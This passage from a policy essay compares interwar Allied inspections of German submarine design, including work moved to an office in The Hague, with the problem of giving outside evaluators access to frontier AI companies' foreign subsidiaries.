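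A more basic objection is that inspection matters more than jurisdiction. The interwar record supports this well. Nobody stopped the IvS designers even while they worked in Kiel, within the inspectors' reach. Inspectors did best at Krupp's works in Essen, where they had regular access and informers. Even a perfectly drafted clause on foreign subsidiaries would have added little if nobody had looked for violations.

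But the Allied inspectors had no right to enter the office in The Hague, and a company could refuse to let regulators into a foreign laboratory for the same reason. American courts can at least order a parent company to produce records it controls, including many of its subsidiary's records. Amodei's proposals would go further by giving outside evaluators inside frontier companies roughly the same access as employees. If the Singapore laboratory shared the parent's code and computing accounts, an evaluator in California could probably see whether the laboratory was using the new model during the wait. The law would have to extend that access to foreign subsidiaries, or the company could move the work to separate systems abroad.
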